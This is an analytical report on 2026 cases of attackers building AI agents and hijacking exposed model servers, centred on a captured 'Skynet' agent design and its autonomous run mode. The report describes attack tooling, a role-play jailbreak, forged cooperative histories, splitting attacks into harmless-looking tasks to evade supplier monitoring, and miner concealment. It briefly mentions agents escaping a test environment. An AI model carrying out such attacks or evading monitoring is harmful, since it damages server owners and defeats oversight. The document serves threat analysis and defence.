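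The four signs are more convincing together. A prepared script would explain the neat commands but would need extra code to recognise the right secret and password on an unfamiliar system. A person could easily pick them out, but would have had to read the results and act on them within seconds, several times in a row. A model in control explains all of this without those difficulties, so it is the most likely explanation for the bastion phase, though a skilled person with a good set of AI-written commands remains possible.

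Sysdig soon reported another intrusion through the same marimo flaw, which took place on 29 May. In *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, Clark attributed it to an agent as well.

### VAPT, an attack tool running on an exposed server

Neither GTG-1002 nor the May attacker is known to have used a hijacked model. GTG-1002 worked through a network of accounts with Anthropic, and Sysdig couldn't see which model, if any, the May attacker used. But some criminals had begun to combine stolen model access with intrusions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which reviewed cases from December 2025 to August 2026, described suspected members of the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole companies' AI keys. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain.

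On 12 June 2026, Sysdig saw an attack tool that used an exposed Ollama server for planning. Clark called it VAPT, after a label in its code. The abbreviation also stands for "vulnerability assessment and penetration testing", the legitimate business of attacking a client's systems to find their weaknesses. This time Sysdig could read the tool's full instructions, as Symantec could with the captured agent's. VAPT is the closest known forerunner of that agent.

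VAPT divided an attack into stages. The model identified the software on a target, matched it to known flaws, and wrote code to test them. In other stages, it looked for passwords in files, chose more files to read, and tried to gain more control of the machine. A controlling stage let the model choose one action after another until it could run commands on the target. At every stage, the instructions described the work as authorised testing, much as GTG-1002's operators had described theirs to Claude.

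The developer had also prepared for two weaknesses of earlier agents. In one version, the model could only propose an attack, and separate, ordinary code checked whether it had worked. This check would catch false claims of success, which had been a problem for GTG-1002. In several stages, the developer also told the model to treat text from a target as data and never as instructions. If the model obeyed, planted messages like Palisade's would no longer expose the agent.

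The first session lasted about eight and a half hours. The developer added some stages and rewrote others during the day. On 14 June, the developer returned with the new stages in place and ran three more sessions totalling about six and a half hours. Clark attributed all four sessions to one actor because they used the same tool and practice targets and came from home internet connections in India.

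The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an Ollama server does not provide. The developer had apparently built VAPT to work with paid services and then switched the address to a free server. The other four were publicly released models, including one modified to remove its refusals. Three of those four were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

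#### What VAPT attacked

Every target Sysdig saw was on a private network. On the first day, VAPT attacked mock web applications that the developer had set up for practice. On 14 June it also tried addresses of the kind used by Hack The Box, a company that provides machines for people to practise hacking.

Clark did not report how often the attacks succeeded. The stage that extracts passwords from stolen files ran well over a hundred times, so VAPT probably got into some of the practice machines, unless the developer supplied sample files.

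The title of Clark's article refers to attackers building offensive tools, but in the text Clark allows that the tool might have a legitimate purpose. A security tester could have built much of it. Still, a legitimate purpose would not entitle the developer to use someone else's server, and the description of the work as "authorised" did not come from the server's owner. Clark did not say whether the server was a customer's or a decoy.

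VAPT therefore shows that someone could develop an attack agent on an exposed server for hours at a time, but it provides no evidence that such an agent could break into a defended company. The captured agent's instructions had a broader aim, directing the model to find new targets on the internet.

### A scale of autonomy

Researchers have proposed several ways to rank how independent such systems are. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars, from level 0, with no tools, to level 5, where a system handles every security task in all conditions without human help. A later guide, *CAI Fluency* (2025), assigns level 4 to systems that can manage a whole security assessment but still need human oversight. These levels mainly measure what a system can do. For comparing attacks, it is more useful to ask who chooses the goal, the targets and the next action.

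| Level | Goal | Targets | Next action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person or fixed rule | Fixed script | Ordinary bots on Palisade's decoys |
| 1 | Person | Person | Person, with a model's advice | Criminals copying text from chatbots in early 2025 |
| 2 | Person | Person | Model, with human approval for major steps | GTG-1002 |
| 3 | Person | Person | Model, without approval for each step | VAPT on its practice machines |
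| 4 | Person | Model | Model, without approval for each step | The captured agent, according to its instructions |
| 5 | Model | Model | Model | None of these cases |

The May intrusion probably reached level 3 during the 113 seconds on the bastion. The level of the attack as a whole is uncertain, because nobody knows who selected the marimo server or whether a person intervened during the long pause. Palisade's eight cases are even harder to classify, because the decoys could be used to test how a visitor responded but not to identify who had sent it.

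Anthropic's later cases mostly resemble level 2. In its September 2026 review, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, but that people still set the targets and reviewed the data theft. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they aren't evidence of how common this was among attackers in general.

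A single scale also leaves out some aspects of autonomy. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) distinguishes at least five dimensions, including how long a system works, how many kinds of action it can take and whether it can create other agents. An agent that runs for two minutes without approval and one that runs for two weeks would both be at level 3, although the second has far more time to do damage or go wrong.

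An attack at a higher level is also not necessarily more successful. GTG-1002 broke into several real organisations even though it needed human approval at every major stage, while VAPT worked more independently but attacked only practice machines.

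## Summer 2026: how the captured agent was designed to work

Unlike VAPT's developer, who kept to practice machines, the captured agent's operators intended to attack other people's servers.

### What the decoy did

According to Antipov's *Нейросети начали сбиваться в банды и взламывать все подряд* (2026), Symantec's decoy replied to the agent's request with a standard message. A decoy like this needs little hardware, because it only has to look like a powerful server from outside. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes how, in April 2026, an investigator disguised a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, as a high-performance private AI server.

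If the operators' program had reached a real model instead of the decoy, the reply could have requested a scan or a break-in, which the program would have carried out on somebody else's system. The decoy's standard message requested nothing, so the program had nothing to carry out. Press accounts emphasise that the decoy ran none of the attackers' tools, but a real model would not have run them either.

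### Why one request contained the whole design

An agent's program resends its material at every step, so the captured request contained the operators' instructions, the tool definitions and a history of earlier exchanges, in which the agent had tested a legal training platform. Some newer services can store a conversation on the supplier's side so that the program doesn't have to resend all of it. The program still has to send the instructions to the server once, so a decoy server can capture them.

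An operator can check a server before sending it anything valuable. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a visitor who used a handful of requests to list an Ollama server's models before sending it 150 tool definitions. A decoy can return a convincing list of models, but a standard message doesn't answer a real question well. Pillar Security had seen resellers test the quality of a server's replies before offering it for sale. The captured agent's operators either skipped such a test or built a program that ignored the result.

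Decoys can collect the same kind of material from people who aren't attacking anyone. The SANS Internet Storm Center's diary, written by volunteer security specialists, described such a case on 31 August 2026. According to the summary in OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, somebody found a decoy that imitated model endpoints and added it to a service offering "free" access to language models. A coding agent then connected to the decoy and sent it data from a real working session, including the session history, the folders the agent was working in, information from the user's file system and a list of the tools on the user's machine.

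The user had probably never heard of the decoy and thought they were using a free model. Like Symantec's decoy, this one triggered no tools, so the user lost only privacy. A malicious server owner could have replied with requests for actions, and the coding agent might then have read or changed files on the user's computer.

The captured agent's operators took the same risk by telling it to act without asking permission. A hostile server owner could in principle have used the server's replies to steer the agent.

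### What the 127,000 requests were

Poireault reported that the decoy logged its 127,000 outside requests between its setup and the publication of Symantec's report. Antipov warned readers not to mistake this total for a count of attacks by the captured agent.

The requests came from tens of thousands of addresses. If there were 20,000, each sent about six requests on average, or fewer if there were more addresses. This fits scanning much better than long runs by attack agents, since an agent sends a new request at every step and could easily send hundreds in an afternoon. The number of attackers is also unclear, because one person can use many addresses. The mining script reached the decoy a day after the agent's instructions did, from a different, rotated address.

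Most of the traffic was of the three kinds Markovic listed. Many visitors asked the decoy which models it had. Others tried stolen API keys. An intruder with many stolen keys can test them automatically on many servers to find any that still work. An intruder doesn't need a stolen key if the owner of an AI gateway has left in place the placeholder key from its setup instructions. Zenity Labs configured a decoy gateway this way, and on 19 March 2026 a visitor used the placeholder key to connect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to it.

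The remaining common type of request was for configuration files, where web applications often keep passwords and keys. A badly configured server will send these files to anyone who requests them by name. Criminals were looking for them long before language models existed and would probably have sent the same requests to any new server on the internet, so these requests are weak evidence of interest in AI.

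Other decoys attracted similar traffic. GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, logged more than 91,000 attack sessions on a fake AI system between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. In one of two campaigns, attackers tried to make AI servers connect to a server under their control. In the other, attackers sent requests to badly configured proxies to find which companies' models they could reach. GreyNoise counted sessions, each of which can contain many requests, so its total doesn't show whether its decoy was busier than Symantec's.

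### The tools offered to the model

The request contained about 74 tool definitions, but the operators' summary in the prompt named only a handful. Perhaps someone wrote the summary for an early version and the program later added definitions automatically. The model would have received the full list and could have requested any tool on it.

Some of the tools were for scanning the whole internet. A scanner reports which addresses respond and, often, what software they run. The model needs this information to choose a target, because most of the other tools work only on particular products.

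The largest group named in the press accounts was for breaking into web software. Antipov listed Django, Laravel, Flask, Werkzeug and Next.js, which programmers use to build websites and web applications, as well as Jupyter, VS Code and Supabase. Jupyter, like the marimo program in the May intrusion, lets people write and run data analysis in a browser. VS Code is a code editor that can also run on a server, and Supabase provides databases for applications.

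These products are very common, and several are popular with people who build AI applications. Some let a developer run code from a browser, and if the machine is on the internet without a password, a stranger can too. The operators also included a tool for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a vulnerable server to access internal systems or local files that the attacker can't reach directly.

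Once the agent was inside a system, other tools would run commands there and copy the databases. One group of these tools extracted data from Prisma, software that applications use to communicate with their databases. The instructions also directed the model to collect configuration files, API keys and database schemas. A schema describes how a database is organized, so it can help an intruder find customer records even though it contains none.

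The agent could run on models reached with stolen API keys as well as on open servers, so the operators could also use a key taken from one target to attack the next. Keys from a company's AI gateway would be the most useful, since they might give access to much stronger models than those on a hobbyist's open server.

Finally, the request included tools for controlling a botnet, a network of infected computers controlled by one operator. The operator can use it to scan from many addresses at once or to send new instructions to all the machines together.

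Symantec's researchers told Poireault that none of the techniques was new. Systems whose owners have fixed known flaws and closed off their development tools should therefore resist most of the agent's tools. The researchers were concerned that combining the techniques lowers the skill needed for a broad campaign: "An operator can hand the model a goal and let it work". Writing or assembling the 74 tools still took considerable skill, but a later user of the agent would not need that skill.

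### From a hijacked model to an infected server

The instructions and tool definitions are detailed enough to reconstruct how an attack was supposed to go. The illustration below uses invented results because the decoy recorded no such attack.

The agent's program first needs a model. It has no model yet to help it search, so an ordinary scanner or the operator has to supply the first address. Suppose the address belongs to an Ollama server that a small company has opened to the internet by mistake. The program requests the list of models, picks one that supports tool-calling, and sends it the instructions and tool definitions. The company is now the model owner, and its server starts running the model for the operators.

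The model's first reply requests a scan of a range of internet addresses. The program runs the scanner from a machine the operators control and sends back a list of servers and the software on each. One server seems to run an old version of a web framework, so the model requests the tool for that framework. The program tries it and reports that the tool failed. The model chooses another server on the list and requests another tool, and this time the program gets in.

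The second server is the target. The model next requests the server's configuration files, and the program copies them and returns the text. The model finds a database password in the text and requests a copy of the database, which the program saves for the operators. The program can return a short confirmation instead of the records, because the model doesn't need to read them all.

The model then sends a request to install a cryptominer. The program installs it, checks that it is running, and can add the machine to the botnet. After that, the model returns to the scan results and chooses another server.

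In this example, the agent needs seven steps after it has found a model: one each for the scan, the failed break-in, the successful break-in, the files, the database, the miner and the botnet. In a real run, most steps would probably fail. A single request to the scanner also counts as one step but may check thousands of addresses, so the number of steps is a poor measure of how many systems an agent has attacked.

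#### How much the model would add

Criminals have used ordinary scripts for years to scan the internet and install cryptominers. A script can try every known weakness on every address with very little computing power, while a model may take several seconds to choose which weakness to try. Using a model could easily slow down a simple mining attack.

A model should be more useful after a break-in, when the agent has to deal with an unfamiliar system, as in the May intrusion. Its usefulness depends heavily on which model the agent finds. A small model, like those on many open Ollama servers, would probably make many bad choices when given 74 tools and a long set of instructions.

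### Skynet mode

Skynet mode, the instruction to carry on without asking permission, makes sense as a way to keep the program running. If the model finishes one break-in and then outputs a question about whether to continue, its reply contains no request for an action, so the program stops. A person using a coding agent can type "yes", but the operators of an attack agent would have to watch it day and night to do the same.

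The program can also check for permission separately from the model. Many coding agents pause before a risky action until the user approves it, even if the model would have gone ahead. An instruction to the model can't switch off this check, so the operators would have had to leave it out of their program. The capture doesn't show whether they did, because the decoy received only the program's request.

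Antipov described Skynet mode as turning a single break-in into a continuous cycle in which the agent would also return to earlier targets. Poireault reported that the design included reinfecting compromised systems. An owner who notices a slow server may delete the miner without fixing the flaw that let the intruder in, and the agent could then use that flaw again. A miner earns its operators a little every hour, so an infection that lasts months is worth far more to them than one that lasts a day.

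The operators still chose the general goal, the tools and the destination of the money before the run started. GTG-1002's operators had also approved each move to a more serious stage of an attack, but Skynet mode removed that approval. This would have avoided delays, but it would also have removed a useful check on the model's mistakes. The model could wrongly record a server as infected and move on, unless the program tested the result itself, as one version of VAPT did.

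#### The limit of 100,000 steps

Agent programs often limit the number of steps so that a model can't get stuck repeating the same action forever at its user's expense. A few dozen steps are enough for most everyday tasks, so a limit of 100,000 is close to no limit.

Reaching 100,000 steps would also take about eleven and a half days without a break at the pace of the attacker in the May intrusion, who sent roughly one block of commands every ten seconds. In the Nankai University survey, half of all open Ollama addresses responded on five days or fewer, so many hijacked servers would stop responding before such a run ended.

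The agent could continue an attack after losing a server, because its program kept the history of the attack and could send it to another compatible model. The next model might be weaker and misinterpret some of what the first one did, but it would not have to start again.

A long run also gives the model more chances to go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described models losing track of their work in longer attacks. Models have improved since, and the captured agent's task is more forgiving than a long break-in at one company because the agent can abandon a difficult target and try the next. But allowing the agent 100,000 steps doesn't show that any available model could use them well.

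### The jailbreak

The operators added a jailbreak to make commercial models cooperate. It presented the theft of secrets as routine programming and used role-play to discourage the model from refusing. The decoy gave the same standard message it would have given anyone, so the capture can't show whether the jailbreak worked on any real model.

It would matter only for some of the models the agent might find. VAPT's developer had used a publicly released model modified to remove its refusals, and persuasion is unnecessary with such a model. Commercial models accessed with a stolen key are more likely to refuse, and their suppliers may also monitor how customers use them. GTG-1002 had made monitoring harder for Anthropic by splitting its attacks into small tasks that looked harmless. The captured agent sent its whole plan in one request and would have sent it again at every step, so a supplier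 monitoring its use would have had many chances to recognise the plan.

### What a full run would cost

"Running a model always costs someone money", Symantec's researchers noted, in a remark that Markovic quoted. For a commercial model, the cost of a run is:

cost = steps × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The input is everything the program sends at each step, and the output is the model's reply. Suppose the program sends 20,000 tokens and the model replies with 500, at prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. All four numbers are assumptions. The 20,000 is plausible for this agent because 74 tool definitions of 200 tokens each would take up 14,800 tokens, leaving 5,200 for the instructions and the history. The prices are round figures, not taken from any supplier's current list.

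Each step then costs $0.06 for input and $0.0075 for output, or $0.0675 in total. A run of 100,000 steps costs $6,750, of which $6,000 is for input. The same run would cost $17,200 at the prices of Claude 2, the model in Sysdig's 2024 calculation.

#### Growing histories

The example assumes that every request is the same length, but an agent's history grows as it works. If each step adds 1,000 tokens of replies and results, and the program resends all of them, the input at step *n* is:

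20,000 + 1,000 × (*n* − 1) tokens

After 100 steps, the program has sent 6.95 million input tokens, compared with 2 million if every request had stayed the same length. The 100th request contains 119,000 tokens, and the 1,000th would contain more than a million. Every model has a limit on how much text it can accept, so the program must shorten the history long before the end of a 100,000-step run.

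Suppose the agent repeatedly lets its requests grow from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, then cuts them back to 20,000. The average input is then 60,000 tokens, and the full run costs $18,750. Cutting more often would save money, but it might remove the record of which servers the model had already tried, and the model might waste steps trying them again.

#### Caching

Suppliers can cache the beginning of a request, which means they keep their processed version of it and charge less when the next request begins the same way. This suits an agent's requests well, because the instructions and tool definitions come first and stay the same. If repeated input costs a tenth of the normal price and all but 2,000 tokens of each request are repeated, the constant-length run costs $1,890.

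| Assumptions for 100,000 steps | Cost per step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 input tokens, no caching | $0.0675 | $6,750 |
| 20,000 input tokens, with caching | $0.0189 | $1,890 |
| Average of 60,000 input tokens, no caching | $0.1875 | $18,750 |
| Average of 60,000 input tokens, with caching | $0.0309 | $3,090 |

The saving would be smaller for an agent that often changed servers or keys, because a new supplier or account would have to process the whole request again. Some suppliers also charge extra when they first store the text, and the table doesn't include that charge.

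#### Who would notice the bill

The $6,750 works out to about $580 a day over eleven and a half days. The criminal proxy that Sysdig studied in early 2025 cost its victims up to $10,800 a day. One copy of the captured agent would therefore produce a much smaller bill than a busy resale business, although operators could run many copies at once. A small company might quickly notice an extra $580 a day, but a large one could mistake it for normal use.

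A self-hosted model has no token charges. If the hijacked computer used an extra 300 watts for the whole run, it would consume about 83 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $12.50 at an assumed 15 cents each. The owner would be more likely to notice slow replies or a noisy fan than the higher electricity bill.

Free access to a model could determine whether mining is worthwhile for the operators. If an infected server earned them 50 cents a day, which is also an assumption, they would need 450 servers mining for 30 days to recover $6,750, or one lasting infection for every 222 steps. Stolen passwords and data might be worth more, but a criminal who wanted only to mine would have little reason to pay for a model at these prices. If someone else paid for the model, even a few infections could be profitable.

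## October 2026: what the published evidence proves

The capture in Symantec's report is strong evidence that somebody sent the instructions it contains. It is much weaker evidence of what the agent could do, and it includes no successful attack. Press accounts often treated three separate claims as one: that attackers wrote and sent the instructions, that the agent could carry them out, and that it did so against real systems.

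### What the capture establishes

Symantec's decoy received the instructions directly, and their content makes an innocent purpose unlikely. A security tester might use a long list of attack tools, as VAPT's developer may have done, but would have no reason to hide miners on strangers' computers.

The capture doesn't show who wrote the agent or how many people used it. Criminals sell, share and copy each other's tools, so the sender of the request may have been a customer or someone trying out a copy. The request could have come from one person running a single copy or from one of a hundred copies running at once.

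A Symantec spokeswoman told the news site The Register that the company had not confirmed any hijacking of real servers, Antipov reported. Hijackings would have been hard to confirm because the decoy recorded only its own visitors. Many self-hosted model servers keep no record of prompts, so the owner of a hijacked model might never find the agent's instructions. The owner of a target might find a miner, but it would look the same whether a model or an ordinary script had directed its installation. The lack of known victims is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

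Better evidence could still turn up. A model owner who logs prompts might find the same instructions in the log. If police seized the machine that ran the operators' program, they might find the history of its attacks. Tools left on a target would help less, since many criminals use the same ones.

### The three earlier checks

The captured request included a history of three checks on a legitimate training platform where people practise hacking. According to that history, the agent looked for flaws and found nothing it could use. This is the only published record of the agent's activity, so it matters whether the checks took place.

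There is reason to think the session history is real. Agent programs routinely resend their history, and the operators may have tried the agent on a practice target before using it elsewhere. The coding agent that connected to a different decoy in August 2026 sent its real session history in the same way. The poor results also make the history more believable, since someone inventing a record to impress a model would probably have included a success.

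However, Antipov noted that the history could have encouraged the model to continue the task. A language model tends to follow the pattern of the conversation it receives, so if the conversation shows a model requesting scans without objection, the next model is more likely to request one too. In the common request format, the sender's program supplies the model's earlier replies, and the server cannot check that any model wrote them. An operator can therefore make up a history of cooperation for a model that has never seen the task. A legal training platform would suit this purpose, because scanning it looks harmless.

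Both explanations could be true. The operators might have saved a real test and attached it to every first request, which would also explain why a request to a new server contained only practice runs. Timestamps or inconsistent details might reveal an invented history, but a careful forger could get these right. The history more likely came from a real test, whatever the operators' reason for keeping it.

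Even a real history would prove little about the agent's ability. It would show that the program, a model and at least some scanning tools had worked together, but not that the agent had broken into a system, stolen a database or installed a miner. The operators might also have paid for the model rather than hijacked it.

The agent's failure to find a flaw is also hard to interpret. Training platforms usually offer practice machines with deliberate weaknesses, but their owners try to keep the main website secure. Three failures on practice machines would be a bad sign, but even a skilled human tester might have found nothing on the main website.

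### The request for a Monero miner

The next day, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a string of text, described only as a command to run, according to Markovic. The string contained a compressed script that would download XMRig, an openly available program for mining Monero, and build it from source code if necessary. To keep the mining secret, the script would give the miner an inconspicuous name and delete activity logs. It could also switch between four mining pools, services that combine the work of many computers and share out the coins they earn. If one pool banned the attacker, the miner could continue with another.

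The script also searched for go2rtc's folders. go2rtc is a program, common in smart homes, that streams video from security cameras. Markovic concluded that the script's author seems to have had camera servers in mind. Such servers can be attractive for mining because they run all day and their owners may rarely look at anything but the video.

Sending such a script to a language model is odd, because the model can decode the text but can't install anything. The sender may have hoped that the endpoint belonged to an agent that had permission to run commands on its owner's machine and might decode and run the script. Or an automated program may have been sending the same text to every server it found. In either case, the request seems to have been an attempt to infect the machine behind the endpoint, whereas the captured agent was meant to use the model there to attack other people's machines.

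#### Did the same people send both requests?

The two requests arrived a day apart at the same decoy, and both aimed to install a hidden cryptominer. The difference in address is only weak evidence of different senders, because Markovic described the address as rotated, meaning that the sender changed it regularly. An operator with a botnet could easily change addresses.

The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests. If it ran for 100 days, which is an assumption, it averaged about 1,270 a day, so some unrelated attack was almost certain to follow soon after the captured instructions. Cohen and Fogel found that attempts to exploit an exposed endpoint begin within hours of it appearing in scan results. Several criminals can find the same server through those results without knowing of each other. A reseller might also pass on requests from many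 customers, as happened with the decoy that somebody added to a "free" model service.

The methods also differed. The agent's instructions gave the model a large set of tools, mainly for attacking web software, and let it choose among them. The mining script was a fixed list of commands and looked for camera software. One group could have used both the agent and the script, but XMRig is too common among criminals to be evidence of a link.

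A shared wallet for the coins or a shared download server would be much better evidence that the same people sent both requests. Without one, it is safer to treat the requests as separate, as Poireault did. If the same people sent both, the script would show that they had a real miner installer ready to use, but not that they had installed the miner on anyone's server.

Some coverage merged the agent's instructions with the later request. Punto Informatico's Italian news article *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali* reported on 29 October that the agent itself orders the installation of XMRig. Markovic and Antipov mention cryptominers when describing the agent's instructions but name XMRig only in connection with the later request.

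### Could a hijacked model do the work?

The agent needed working tools as well as a capable model, but the decoy received only descriptions of the tools. A programmer can write a description in a minute but may need days to build a reliable tool for breaking into web software, so some of the 74 tools described may have been unfinished or outdated. However, many of the techniques were well known and the operators could have adapted existing attack programs, so there is no particular reason to think most of the tools were fake.

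The model's ability would depend on which endpoint the agent found. Small models, which are common on open Ollama servers, would have trouble with such a long request. To save memory, many owners limit how much text a model can process at once, and the server may cut off the rest. A request with 74 tool definitions could exceed that limit before the attack began.

A model that can read everything still has to make many sensible choices in a row. If a task needs 20 correct choices and each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per choice, it rises to about 82%. Real agents can notice some of their mistakes and try again, so a good model will do better than this calculation suggests. A small model may do worse, because it can misread an early result and build on the error.

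But the captured agent did not need to succeed often. If it spent an average of five steps on each target, a run of 100,000 steps would cover 20,000 targets. One success in 2,000 would give it ten infected servers, which would earn $150 in 30 days at the 50 cents a day per server assumed earlier. That would be a small profit if the model was stolen, but a terrible return if the attacker had to pay for it. The agent could therefore work with a weak model and still be no better than the scripts behind older mining attacks.

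#### Leading models

The best commercial models are far more capable. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both completed a simulated 32-step intrusion by April 2026, and the captured agent's usual task was shorter. With good tools, a model of this class could probably have broken into some badly protected servers. The simulation had weak defences, so it is a poor guide to how such a model would perform against well-protected servers.

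The operators would have needed a stolen key or an open AI gateway to access such a model, and a way past the model's refusals and its supplier's monitoring. They would have avoided these obstacles by using a large, publicly released model modified to remove its refusals. A model that large needs several expensive processors, so the agent would be more likely to find one on a company's server or a rented machine than on a home computer.

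Evidence from real operations also suggests that models can do part of this work. The security company Deepwatch described an agent that failed to break into its first targets because they lacked the settings the attack needed. Without being told to, it looked for more valuable targets with a search engine for internet-connected systems, chose a different product and obtained code for attacking it. The captured agent would have needed to make similar decisions after a failed attempt. But when login checks blocked the automated attempts of the agent Deepwatch described, a person took over and attacked other products by conventional means, a role that Skynet mode did not include.

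*How AI Revived a Stalled Attack on a U.S. Retailer* describes a September 2026 attack in which Symantec found an even larger human role. The intruders had made little progress while typing commands by hand. After they began using what appeared to be AI-written commands, they got from the victim's monitoring software to a second server in about ten minutes. The pauses between commands suggested that a person was copying results to an AI tool and pasting its next suggestion back. This is good evidence that a model can help intruders with an unfamiliar system inside a real company, but not that it could have done the work without a person.

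The agent could therefore probably have carried out some successful attacks if it had working tools and a leading model that cooperated. It would have been much less capable with a typical open home server. The capture doesn't show which of these the operators had, if either.

### Was this a shift?

Symantec's researchers concluded that the activity "marks a shift in how attackers are using AI", according to Poireault. Earlier criminals often tried to trick public chatbots into giving forbidden help, but these operators built a model into an attack tool.

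The researchers also argued that combining known techniques in one agent lowers the skill an attacker needs. Criminals using separate tools to scan the internet, steal passwords and install miners had to decide what to do with each result, but the captured agent's operators left those decisions to the model.

This part of Symantec's argument is plausible but untested. Nobody has reported a beginner using the agent, and its tools would need regular updates as software makers fixed the flaws they exploit. An inexperienced user might also fail to notice when the model's output described a break-in that never happened. GTG-1002's operators needed enough skill to catch such mistakes.

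The change had also begun before Symantec's discovery. GTG-1002 had built a model into an attack framework by September 2025, and Clark published the VAPT case on 17 June 2026, under a title that described attackers using stolen AI computing power to build attack agents. The captured agent's main addition was its plan to search for strangers' systems and attack them continuously without a person choosing each target. That is an important design change, but there is no evidence yet of what it achieved.

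Other companies have made similarly strong claims about the wider trend. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". A broad increase in attacks by agents would make Symantec's interpretation more believable, but it wouldn't show that this particular agent worked.

#### Symantec's commercial interest

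Symantec sells security products, so it benefits when customers worry about new threats. Symantec's owner, Broadcom, published an earlier paper on AI by the same Threat Hunter Team (Broadcom, 2025). The paper first described AI-assisted phishing, malicious software and attacks by agents. It then described Broadcom's own defences, including systems that detect suspicious behaviour and predict an attacker's next move, under the heading "Leveraging AI in Defense: Decades of Experience".

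Symantec's commercial interest gives readers a reason to want independent evidence, especially as the company ran the decoy and chose how to present what it recorded. But Symantec also made its discovery less dramatic by acknowledging that the techniques were old, that the decoy had not run the tools and that the company had confirmed no hijacking of real servers.

Symantec was similarly restrained in its later report on the retailer, although calling the attack autonomous could have attracted more attention. It had high confidence that the attackers had used AI, but only moderate confidence that a person had relayed the commands. In the same report, Symantec said it had investigated dozens of AI-assisted attacks since May 2026, most of them in September. This is evidence that intruders are using AI more, but "AI-assisted" covers much more than agents that work alone.

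#### The name "Skynet"

The operators chose the name Skynet, which made their instructions sound more advanced than the evidence can support. Others had already used the name. Check Point Research described malware that its author had called Skynet and that someone in the Netherlands uploaded to VirusTotal, a file-checking service, in June 2025. It contained text meant to mislead AI models that examined it. The researchers also mentioned an older botnet called Skynet that could mine cryptocurrency and flood websites with traffic.

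The shared name isn't evidence that the three are connected, because it is an obvious choice for anyone who wants to make malicious software sound frightening. The older botnet is still a useful comparison because it combined infected computers with cryptocurrency mining without needing a language model to direct it.

### Why "rogue agent" misleads

Several headlines presented the agent's instructions as things it had done or could do. A Norwegian article by Knudsen (2026) was titled *«Skynet»-agent kaprer KI-modeller og kan utføre 100.000 steg helt uten mennesker* ("'Skynet' agent hijacks AI models and can carry out 100,000 steps entirely without people"), and its standfirst called this a frightening new method of attack. The 100,000 steps were only the limit in the operators' instructions.

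Antipov wrote cautiously about what the decoy had recorded, but he carelessly claimed in the headline that neural networks had begun forming gangs and hacking everything without human help.

In Taiwan, 商傳媒's *惡意AI代理啟動「天網模式」 鎖定外洩大型語言模型發動資安攻擊* (2026) reported that researchers had nicknamed the agent Skynet and that its attack was still under way. The name came from the operators, who used it for one mode of operation. Many unrelated attackers were still searching for unprotected AI servers, but their activity did not show that this agent was still running.

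The article also linked Skynet mode with AI that had escaped control, and Punto Informatico mentioned recent incidents with out-of-control agents before introducing the case. Fadilpašić called the agent "rogue". This gets the agent's relationship with its operators backwards, because if it had scanned the internet for days and infected every weak server it found, it would have been doing exactly what they wanted.

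The distinction affects what could have prevented the harm. A model that refused the criminals' instructions would have been more useful, as would a model owner who kept strangers out. Making an agent follow its operators more faithfully would not help when the operators are criminals, and might make their attacks more reliable. "Rogue" better describes the events in Information Age's *1,200 AI agents went rogue inside OpenAI* (2026) and the related Hugging Face incident of July 2026. According to Bitsight's *AI Guardrails Won't Protect Your Supply Chain Alone*, the models in that incident were undergoing legitimate security tests and went beyond their intended test environment.

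## October to December 2026: evidence from other decoys and real attacks

Symantec's decoy captured a plan to hijack AI models and use them in attacks, but it did not capture an attack. In autumn 2026, other investigators published evidence about separate parts of such a plan: strangers probing open AI servers, attackers using models to help break into real organisations, and hijacked accounts running up huge bills. None of these cases is known to be linked to the captured agent.

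### Are strangers looking for exposed models?

Vectoral, a fraud detection company, switched on 14 decoy AI servers in late October. Lenhard reported on 5 December that they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. That is nearly 1,100 per decoy per day. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and within a week 700 to 1,000 different addresses were connecting each day.

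| Type of request | Share of requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Model lists, version numbers and health checks | 76.5% | 9,853 |
| Searches for passwords, keys and configuration files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Attacks on other software, which the decoys did not run | 6.4% | 1,427 |
| Use of the model without permission | 5.8% | 630 |
| Jailbreaks and attempts to extract hidden instructions | 1.8% | 32 |
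| Searches for MCP servers and other agent tools | 1.4% | 2,161 |
| Tampering with models or administration functions | 0.7% | 342 |

The address column adds up to more than 11,312 because some visitors did several of these things. Only about 6% of addresses asked a model to generate anything. The rest can't all have been would-be hijackers, because researchers counting open servers also request model lists, as the Nankai University survey did every day for a year. Vectoral did not separate researchers from criminals, so the 630 addresses that used a model without permission are a better guide to the number of hijackers than the 11,312 total. Even so, one person can use many addresses, and somebody may later use models that a scanner only listed.

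Lenhard's text gives 2,161 as the number of requests looking for MCP servers, while the table gives it as the number of addresses that sent them. The table is probably right, because these requests made up 1.4% of the total, or about 6,000. If so, almost one in five addresses was used to look for tools that a model could use as well as for the model itself.

#### Checking that the model is real

The most common prompts were variations on a riddle in which a farmer has 30 sheep, all but 20 run away, and the model has to say how many are left. The numbers changed every time, so a decoy with a stored answer would fail. The riddle may also have helped visitors judge a model's quality, because a weak one subtracts 20 from 30. Other visitors asked the model for its true name, regardless of the name the server had given it.

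One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times over the four weeks, an average of about once every six minutes. This looks more like a program checking that a server still works than a person using it. Resellers have an obvious use for such a check, but Vectoral did not identify the client.

Symantec's decoy, with its one standard message, would have failed the sheep riddle.

#### Few visitors wanted help with an attack

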